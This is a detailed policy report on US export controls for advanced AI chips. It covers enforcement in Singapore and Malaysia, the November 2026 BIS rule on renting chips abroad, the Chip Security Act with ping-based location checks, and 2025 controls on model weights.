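Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but its police can act when someone breaks Singaporean law. According to Singapore Law Watch, Shanmugam explained that a false statement made in Singapore about the servers' final destination would be an offence there. If a buyer in Singapore told its supplier the truth and then re-exported the servers in breach of American rules, the police might have no fraud to investigate.

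Singapore has this policy because it trades heavily with both the United States and China, and would soon face conflicting demands if it enforced every foreign restriction. It also wants companies to be able to do business there with confidence, and smuggling cases damage that reputation too. Its decision to investigate after an anonymous tip shows that concern for its reputation can outweigh concern about conflicting demands.

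Malaysia has stronger commercial reasons for caution, because it hosts many of the data centres. In June 2025 its trade ministry promised firm action against companies that broke Malaysian or international trade rules, according to Fortune (2025). A month later the government began requiring a permit for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips. Malaysian officers can now act on a missing permit without proving fraud, which Singapore's police cannot do. But the officers still need to know what is in a shipment, and a dishonest exporter will not apply for a permit.

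A government that is willing to investigate may still depend on another for evidence. In 2025, Singapore asked the United States for information about Super Micro, and American prosecutors charged one of the company's founders the following March. The prosecutors may have withheld the information to protect their own case, but Singapore's police had to investigate without evidence that only American officials could supply.

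## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Instead of smuggling chips across a border, a Chinese company can rent them in Malaysia and use them over a network. US export law did little to stop this until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect. The rule makes a chip's licence depend on who rents it, as well as on who owns it and where it is.

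### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS controls the movement of goods, software and technical information, but a customer who rents a machine receives only the results of its calculations. BIS also took the view that a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

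The opinion mattered much more to Chinese companies after BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022. From November 2023, a Chinese-owned firm in Kuala Lumpur needed a licence to install a single H100 in its own building, but it could rent a thousand of them from a neighbouring company without a licence. It could also download any model it trained on them.

BIS narrowed the gap slightly in May 2025. It warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese company would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

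The legality of the older rentals is now less clear. Wiley says US controls did not bar them, but the November rule includes assertions about their legal status that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". This matters to any operator that served Chinese customers before November, because BIS can penalise past violations.

### How much Chinese companies rented

BIS did not say how much computing power is involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The public evidence consists of individual cases.

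Megaspeed is the largest of them. Its imports in customs data total $4.6 billion, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals with NVIDIA, which may include later orders. Neither figure measures the share of the chips that served Chinese customers. But even a tenth of the 136,000 chips in the customs data would supply about 215 million TPP, if counted as H100s.

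The Wall Street Journal described a smaller arrangement in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 server racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use them. At the B200's rating, the chips total about 83 million TPP.

In the Malaysian state of Johor, Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) attributes this to The New York Times. Reporters uncovered these cases one at a time, so the total could be much larger.

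### When a data centre's customers trigger a licence

The first part of the rule covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A seller needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer them if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. In practice, these are mainly Chinese companies. BIS promises to review applications case by case.

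Wiley points out that BIS has narrowed its 2009 position but not abandoned it. BIS still controls the chips rather than their rental, but using the chips to serve a Chinese customer can now require a licence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access itself under export law.

#### Whose headquarters count

The test applies to both the company that uses the machines and its ultimate parent, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin or Dubai counts as Chinese. The rule also covers indirect access, so renting to a Chinese customer through a Singaporean reseller still requires a licence.

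The control can apply to a data centre in any foreign country. Johnson describes it as applying to data centres in countries under arms embargoes, but BIS aimed it mainly at those elsewhere. It doesn't seem to cover data centres in the United States, because a sale within the United States is not an export, and BIS's "in-country" transfers take place inside a foreign country. If so, Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States, where officials can at least question the operator more easily.

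#### What the seller must know

BIS's regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding unwelcome facts. A server maker with no sign of a Chinese customer does not need a licence under this part of the rule. One that has read a business plan naming Alibaba as the data centre's main tenant does need a licence, even if the purchase order doesn't mention Alibaba.

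#### The threshold and linked sites

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which 758 H100s just exceed. The limit is on the chips' combined speed, not on how long they are rented, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for three years and stay below it but would exceed it by renting 800 for a month.

BIS's introduction to the rule doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. One passage refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, another to "companies". With separate limits, an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms without a licence, whereas the second firm would take the data centre over a combined limit. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and how use is added up to be key issues for industry to raise with BIS before comments close on 19 January 2027.

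BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across connected buildings. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

#### Changes after the sale

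An operator might buy chips to serve a Malaysian bank in 2026 and lose that customer in 2027. If it then rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, it needs a licence even though the chips have not moved, because BIS treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. Whoever owns or operates the data centre at that point must get the licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

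US export law often exempts a foreign-made product if American components are only a small part of its value. BIS's new control removes this exemption when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use, so a company cannot then avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign server.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one by then must stop or "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be relying on operators' need for more chips, since existing services may involve no new transfer to punish. The threat is weaker against an operator that already has all the hardware it wants for the next few years.

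#### The exceptions

The rule requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception is hard to police because a company can use the same chips to recommend videos by day and train a language model at night. An operator could not tell which the company was doing from the contract alone.

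There is also temporary relief for shipments already on their way. Exporters had 30 days to complete qualifying deliveries.

### The separate requirement for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a BIS licence for advanced chips that go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or that change hands within one of those countries, regardless of who an operator's customers are. The five countries join a group, including the Gulf states and several Central Asian countries, for which BIS has restored the licence requirements it had before the AI Diffusion Rule.

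The exclusion for companies with an American headquarters or parent requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS will therefore learn how many chips American companies are sending to these countries without deciding on each shipment. Its summary applies the exclusion only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese customer would apparently still need a licence under the other part.

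### Three customers

#### A Chinese company renting 500 H100s

Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 500 H100s from a Malaysian operator in Johor. They total 7.9 million TPP, roughly two-thirds of the limit.

If the operator has no other Chinese customers, it can serve this one without a licence. It would still need a licence to import the chips now, because it is a Malaysian company in Malaysia. If the same customer rented 500 B200s, it would use 18 million TPP and exceed the limit.

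#### The same company at two linked sites

The Shanghai company then rents another 500 H100s from the operator at a second site. If the operator runs the two sites as one system, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the service needs a licence. If it runs them separately, each stays at 7.9 million and neither needs a licence.

The company could get the same result by renting the second 500 from an unrelated operator, and neither operator would necessarily know about the other's contract. Splitting the chips would make it harder to train one large model on all of them, since the machines must constantly exchange data. It would matter much less for running finished models or many small experiments.

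The Shanghai company could also need a licence if a fast cable joined two separate sites in 2027, because the company would then have access to more than 12 million TPP at linked data centres.

#### A Malaysian operator with no Chinese clients

The first part of the rule does not affect a Malaysian company that has no Chinese customers and wants 500 H100s to serve local banks, but the second part requires its supplier to get a licence. BIS's summary gives no minimum quantity. An American-owned competitor in Malaysia can receive the same chips without a licence.

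The operator can keep using chips it installed before November. It would need a licence to sell some of them to another Malaysian company, unless the buyer had an American headquarters or parent.

Oddly, a Norwegian operator could buy 500 H100s and rent all of them to the Shanghai company without a licence, while the Malaysian operator with no Chinese clients needs permission to buy any.

### Outsiders who can still buy chips

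The rental control adds to the headquarters test, which applies to the company that receives the chips and which BIS restated in May 2026. According to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, the Diffusion Rule had moved the part of that test that covered the more powerful category of chips, so exporters had been least certain about those chips.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", but the limits differ. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia needs a licence to receive one advanced chip, yet it can rent several hundred without a licence.

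BIS's policy towards China itself is also less strict than the headquarters test implies. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed sales of some chips there, including NVIDIA's H200, case by case. The conditions include customer checks, a limit on volume, and a test of every shipment by an independent laboratory before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states (Federal Register, 2026). In the same week as the policy change, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so bringing them to the United States for testing also earns the government tariff revenue.

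A Chinese company's legal position now depends on the chip and on the form of access:

| What a Chinese company wants | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| To buy H200s for a data centre in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
| To buy B200s for a data centre in China | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| To buy H200s or B200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
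| To rent up to 12 million TPP in another country | No licence for the service |
| To rent more than that | Licence needed; case-by-case review |

The January policy allows far more computing power than the rental threshold does. If all 879,000 chips that BIS had reportedly approved for China were H200s, they would total about 13.9 billion TPP, more than 1,100 times the limit on unlicensed rentals.

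This makes the rental rule look misplaced, since renting leaves the United States with more control than selling. An operator in Malaysia can close an account, and BIS can put pressure on the operator, but neither can switch off an H200 in Shanghai. The best defence of the rule is that Chinese companies were renting newer chips than they could buy. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, well above the ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case sales to China. But the rental rule's threshold counts only total computing power, so a Chinese company can still rent 333 B200s in Johor without a licence, even though it has little chance of getting one in Shanghai.

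### Hidden owners

An operator must find out where each customer's ultimate parent is based, which can be hard when the customer is owned through holding companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries.

That duty is wider than the licence requirement. If a Chinese investor owns 40% of a company run from Singapore with no parent company, the operator should discover the investor but may not need a licence. A company can also pass the test honestly by moving. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A test based on ownership or the founders' nationality would cover such companies, but it would also cover many businesses with no remaining connection to China.

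BIS has struggled with hidden ownership elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List's restrictions to certain affiliates of listed organisations, to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries. Less than two months later it suspended the change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Unless BIS extended it, the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, ten days before the rental rule took effect.

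### What an operator can find out

Even a careful operator may see only the first company in a chain of customers. In the Johor case, YTL was the landlord, Speedmatrix operated the chips and Alibaba was reportedly the user. Speedmatrix would have known whom it was working for. YTL would have had to rely on what Speedmatrix told it, although a landlord might notice if a new tenant had far more machines than its known business could need.

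Like chip sellers, operators can lose business by asking too many questions. Officials must discover a rental before they can punish an operator that ignored warning signs.

BIS could have required operators to identify and report every customer above a certain size, as the Diffusion Rule would have required of national validated end users. Officials could then have compared regular reports across operators and spotted, for example, a Chinese customer renting 500 chips from each of several operators. But reporting would also have added costs to thousands of ordinary rentals and given the US government a list of foreign companies' customers, which allies might not have accepted.

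### The choice of countries

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for publishing no country-by-country evidence of diversion. It also questions whether new licence requirements would achieve more than enforcing the existing ones better.

The four Southeast Asian countries are plausible choices because the known rentals took place mainly in that region, and several smuggling investigations involve servers that passed through Singapore or Malaysia. Brazil is harder to explain. TikTok, whose parent ByteDance is based in Beijing, announced plans in 2025 for a very large data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará, but BIS has not given this as a reason.

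Without published reasons, a government cannot tell what to change to get off the list. Malaysia already requires a permit to export American AI chips, but it does not know whether BIS considered the permit inadequate, badly enforced or irrelevant. Publishing all the evidence might expose informants or current investigations, but BIS could publish the criteria, such as the number of failed end-use checks, without naming companies.

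Demand may also move to other countries, since a Chinese company that finds it harder to rent in Malaysia can look for an operator in India or Kazakhstan. The limit of 12 million TPP still applies in India, but BIS does not review each sale of chips there, so it is less likely to notice that an operator's plans depend on a Chinese customer.

### A fixed limit while AI gets cheaper

A limit in TPP adjusts for faster chips, because fewer of them are needed to reach the total, but not for better training methods, which let a company build an equally good model with fewer operations.

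In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a company renting 12 million TPP at a later date could do as much as one renting the following amount in November 2026:

E = 12 million × 2^(t ÷ 8)

Here E is the equivalent TPP and t is the number of months since November 2026. After two years, E would be 96 million. To keep the limit equally strict, BIS would have to lower it to 1.5 million TPP by then, or about 95 H100s. The estimate is uncertain because Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which would put E between 39 million and 334 million after two years.

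The limit still allows a large training run. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of processor time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower connections to each other. A company renting 757 H100s, the most the limit allows, could supply the same number of hours in about five months. However, DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, and V3 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a company at the limit would not be close to the leaders.

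A fixed limit may hold up reasonably well if BIS wants to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, because the leading American companies benefit from the same improvements in methods and have far larger clusters. But if BIS wants to prevent a particular danger, such as a model that can help design a weapon, the limit gets weaker every year because such a model requires less and less computing power.

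A fixed limit also becomes a nuisance for operators as chips improve. NVIDIA's Rubin chips come in racks of 72, and two racks already exceed the limit. The rule will cover ever smaller installations, many of them for routine business, even as the work possible below the limit becomes more advanced. BIS can change the number without waiting for Congress, but its summary includes no commitment to review it regularly.

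### Reactions in Washington and abroad

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect America's lead in AI.

BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. BIS normally writes chip rules itself and asks other departments for comments. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called the arrangement unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

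Commerce's position is less certain than McGuire suggests. Shortly before publication, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the work itself and that the rule might help it answer its critics. Either way, the episode shows that BIS does not always decide the insider tests, even though it has the legal power to set them, so a foreign government that negotiates only with BIS may be talking to the wrong department.

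The rule also applies to data centres in allied countries. An Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company can qualify for EU-funded time at an AI Gigafactory, but an operator that gave it access to more than 12 million TPP might now need an American licence. In Abu Dhabi, G42 can receive chips without a licence until at least April 2027, but it would need one to rent more than 758 H100s to a Chinese laboratory. This requirement closes much of the gap that BIS left in its July rule for the UAE.

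Among the five countries, Singapore asked for trusted access and offered to help check how companies use chips. Tan reported on 24 November that Malaysia was preparing an advisory to warn data-centre operators about companies on American blacklists. The advisory would help operators recognise those companies, but the new control covers every company headquartered in China, the great majority of which are on no blacklist.

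Banks have moved faster than governments. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders are delaying loans to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, part of a $48 billion lending boom in Southeast Asia. More lenders now want proof of an American export licence before they release money for chips, so a bank can stop a purchase without an export officer. But banks mainly care about repayment, which gives them a strong reason to check that the chips can be delivered lawfully and less reason to monitor who rents them afterwards.

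## The Chip Security Act and checks on where chips are

BIS can refuse a licence before a chip is shipped, but after delivery it relies on tips, company records and a few inspectors to find out where the chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require advanced chips sold abroad to come with a way to check their location. NVIDIA has already begun to require location software for some foreign customers.

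### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks for exported AI chips. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

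The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*). Its main provisions, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

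Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could choose inspections of the buyer's site, statements from companies or signals from the chip itself. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let a company headquartered in the US certify that it had kept continuous and secure control of its chips. This would have given American companies an easier route, as the exemption in BIS's November rule does.

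The committee text limits the duty to what is practicable, using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Companies would not have to invent new techniques, but they would have grounds to argue that no suitable one exists yet. The requirement would not cover chips already installed abroad unless their owners moved or sold them.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. A company that knows the date of a visit can bring missing servers back for the day. The quoted wording neither prevents Commerce from ordering surprise visits nor requires it to.

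### Support, opposition and progress in Congress

Supporters of the Chip Security Act include Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, and Republicans who want stricter limits on China. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group, argues that BIS cannot keep up with large-scale smuggling without location checks. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* calls the bill a measured approach. GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology and stands to gain from the bill, supports it in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* (2026).

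The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in showing that the bill can work, but NVIDIA's own location software makes his account plausible.

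In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the bill and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his endorsement as the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills. The best known of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

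The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package. Banks said Cotton's export-control legislation was "baked into" it but did not name the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the final text.

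### How signal delay limits a chip's location

Ping-based location verification is the proposal researchers have studied most closely. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result, while the server times the round trip. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare a reply in advance. The signature shows which chip's key signed the reply.

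Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. They must go out and come back, so the greatest possible distance between server and chip is

d = 200 × T ÷ 2

where d is in kilometres and T is the round trip in milliseconds. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even Sanya, at China's southern tip, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. The reply therefore rules out both cities, but the chip could be in Singapore, anywhere in peninsular Malaysia or on much of the Indonesian island of Sumatra.

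More servers can narrow the area. If a chip replied to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds, it would have to be less than 200 km from that city, which would rule out Singapore, about 310 km away. But signal delay is too imprecise to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which has many data centres and lies just across a narrow strait.

Cable detours, network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign all add delay, which can make a chip appear farther away than it is, never nearer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that a smuggler who deliberately slows the reply only widens the area where the chip might be. A smuggler could place the chip somewhat farther away by using a radio link, which carries signals at almost 300 km per millisecond. In the Singapore example, that would extend the limit to 1,500 km, still short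 of Sanya.

The server needs a much faster reply when it is closer to China. Taipei is about 250 km from Fuzhou in mainland China, so a server in Taipei could rule out Fuzhou only if the chip answered within 2.5 milliseconds. Every millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds 100 km to its possible distance from the server. A chip in Taiwan with a slow connection could fail the test without having moved, so officials would need other evidence before accusing its owner of smuggling.

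The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that signal delay is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. Signal delay is also harder to fake, because someone can imitate a satellite's radio signal near a GPS receiver but cannot make a reply from Shenzhen reach Singapore faster than light.

The secret key is a weaker point. If smugglers extracted it, an ordinary computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. That result does not cover a chip's distance from a server, and a system for hundreds of thousands of chips would need much larger tests.

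### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration of location checking on an H100. NVIDIA began selling that chip years before the bill, so at least some existing chips can support location checks without a redesign.

NVIDIA introduced a free tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the condition, integrity and number of the chips. The service combines these data with signal delays to estimate where the equipment is, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that NVIDIA confirmed the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

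Fleet Intelligence was optional for customers at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neocloud" providers (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The announcement does not extend the requirement to other buyers, such as a foreign bank or university that runs its own machines.

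Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly as many as Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. NVIDIA's announcement includes no accuracy measurements, such as a typical error in kilometres or a rate of false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the tool would detect a move from Johor to Bangkok or only a move to another continent.

Resellers may find the software worth the trouble. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said the company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval for chips. He also complained that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

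### What a location leaves unknown

A fast reply shows that a chip was in a certain area at a certain moment, but not who was using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU would pass the test in either case. A chip in Johor would also pass if its operator rented it to a Shanghai laboratory, even where BIS now requires a licence for that service.

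The check also does not show what the chip is being used for, because the delay would be the same whether the chip was training a language model or forecasting the weather.

Missing replies are also hard to interpret. A smuggler has no reason to connect a stolen chip to a landmark server, so officials are more likely to get no reply than one showing that the chip is in Shenzhen. But a chip may also fail to reply because it is broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Someone has to decide how long a chip can go without replying before an inspector visits, and the owner of a secure military or hospital system may never want it to answer an outside server.

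### The dispute over remote shut-off

One way to deal with silent chips would be to make them stop working unless they received regular permission. This would give the United States a power over delivered chips that it lacks in Abu Dhabi. It would also let Washington disable an ally's hospital or research computers during a trade dispute. European governments that want their data centres immune from foreign interference could hardly accept that.

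The location check itself includes no shut-off, but the fear of one has some basis in the bill's history, because the May 2025 text also required officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function. In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and secret entry points would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws.

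China raised similar suspicions in late July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). NVIDIA denied that its chips had kill switches or hidden access. China also wants its companies to buy domestic processors, so its complaint is weak evidence of a real flaw, but it shows how easily a rival can use such fears against an American supplier. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, warned in Marketplace (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the goal is American supremacy in AI.

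The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that ping-based software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and couldn't be used to see a customer's models, data or calculations. The group adds that chip companies already collect more revealing information about their customers than the bill would require.

That reply works well for a simple ping, which needs little more than a signature and a time, but it is less reassuring about Fleet Intelligence, which gathers other data from the customer's servers. NVIDIA has open-sourced the tool, so buyers can examine the code they install. They still have to trust the chip's internal software and any later updates from NVIDIA. An ally worried about its chips being shut off would need a promise covering those updates as well as location data.

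### Comparing pings, inspections and customer checks

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared several ways to locate chips on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others, including GPS, video inspections and inventory software, fell short on security, and some had further weaknesses.

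In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that his team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This strongly supports using pings as a first check, although the result depends on how the team modelled smugglers' behaviour. Inspectors are still needed to follow up suspicious delays, which don't prove that a chip has been diverted.

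IAPS estimated that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports that pings would require 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, $12.5 million would buy about 370 chips. Both estimates are small compared with the value of the trade the pings would monitor, but investigators would also have to follow up the alarms.

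Inspection costs rise with every site, and BIS has few officers abroad. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments, as Reuters found and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. A device in the packaging can lead agents to a smuggler's warehouse but is of little use once someone unpacks the servers.

Customer checks cost the government less because cloud companies pay for most of them. NVIDIA reportedly added a crude check of its own in November 2026, demanding that foreign cloud companies earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). If revenue were proportional to chip use, a company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers and still pass, more than six times the number that triggers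 BIS's licence requirement.

| Check | What it can find | Coverage | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | A chip far from its declared site | Any connected chip, many times a day | Chip companies or the government | Cannot identify users; offline chips do not answer |
| Physical inspection | Missing servers and false addresses | A sample of sites | Mostly the government | The owner can move machines after the visit |
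| Customer check | A renter's hidden owners or implausible business | Customers who deal directly with the cloud company | Cloud companies | Resellers can conceal the real user |

Suppose an operator in Johor owns 1,000 H100s and secretly sells 400 to a buyer in Shenzhen. Pings would probably give the first sign, when the 400 chips stopped responding, and an inspector could confirm that they were gone. If the operator instead kept all 1,000 and rented them to a Shanghai company through a Singaporean reseller, only a careful customer check would have a chance of exposing the arrangement.

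CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on one. It also wants a trusted third party, certified by BIS, to run the landmark servers. NVIDIA now runs its own system and sells to the customers it monitors.

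## Model weights that leave the trusted group

Stolen model weights, unlike smuggled chips, leave no empty rack behind, and a copy can reach another country before anyone notices. The time the transfer takes is

T = 8 × P × b ÷ R

where T is in seconds, P is the number of parameters (individual weights), b is the bytes used to store each one, and R is the speed of the connection in bits per second. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills a terabyte. A 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, moves that in 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes.

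The model's owner can slow the theft by limiting traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. But the limit protects only the owner's copy. A customer or allied agency that lawfully receives the weights needs equally good defences, because a leak from any copy would let the weights out of the trusted group.

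Unlike chips, weights do not wear out, and any copy can be copied again. Someone who has them can also train away the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or hacking.

### The export control of 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule contained the only general export control the United States has placed on model weights. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count included later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) but not collecting and preparing data. BIS considered training operations a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities. It did not control models below the threshold because copies were already stored around the world.

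BIS would presume approval for applications from the 18 favoured partners and denial for all others. It reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of all the model's capabilities. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could receive weights without a licence anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries, if they met security conditions. Because this exemption depended on where a company was based, a French company could have held a copy in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean company would have needed one to hold a copy in Paris.

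Published weights were exempt. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models, including those for small companies and safety researchers, outweighed the risks for the time being. Companies could also train a published model further, within limits, without making it subject to the control.

A related exemption made the threshold move. BIS did not control a closed model if it took fewer operations to train than a developer would need to match the best published model. A licence requirement therefore applied only when

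C > the larger of 10^26 and C(open)

where C is the number of operations used to train the closed model, and C(open) is the number needed to equal the best open one. Suppose an American company had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. BIS would have controlled its weights. If a Chinese company then published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold would have risen to that figure, and the American company could have exported its weights without a licence.

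BIS argued that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model when a better one was free. That is sound as far as it goes, but it meant that foreign developers could narrow US controls by releasing better open models. It also limited how long the control on any closed model could last. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. If BIS had been enforcing the rule then, its control on a new closed model would probably have lapsed within about half a year.

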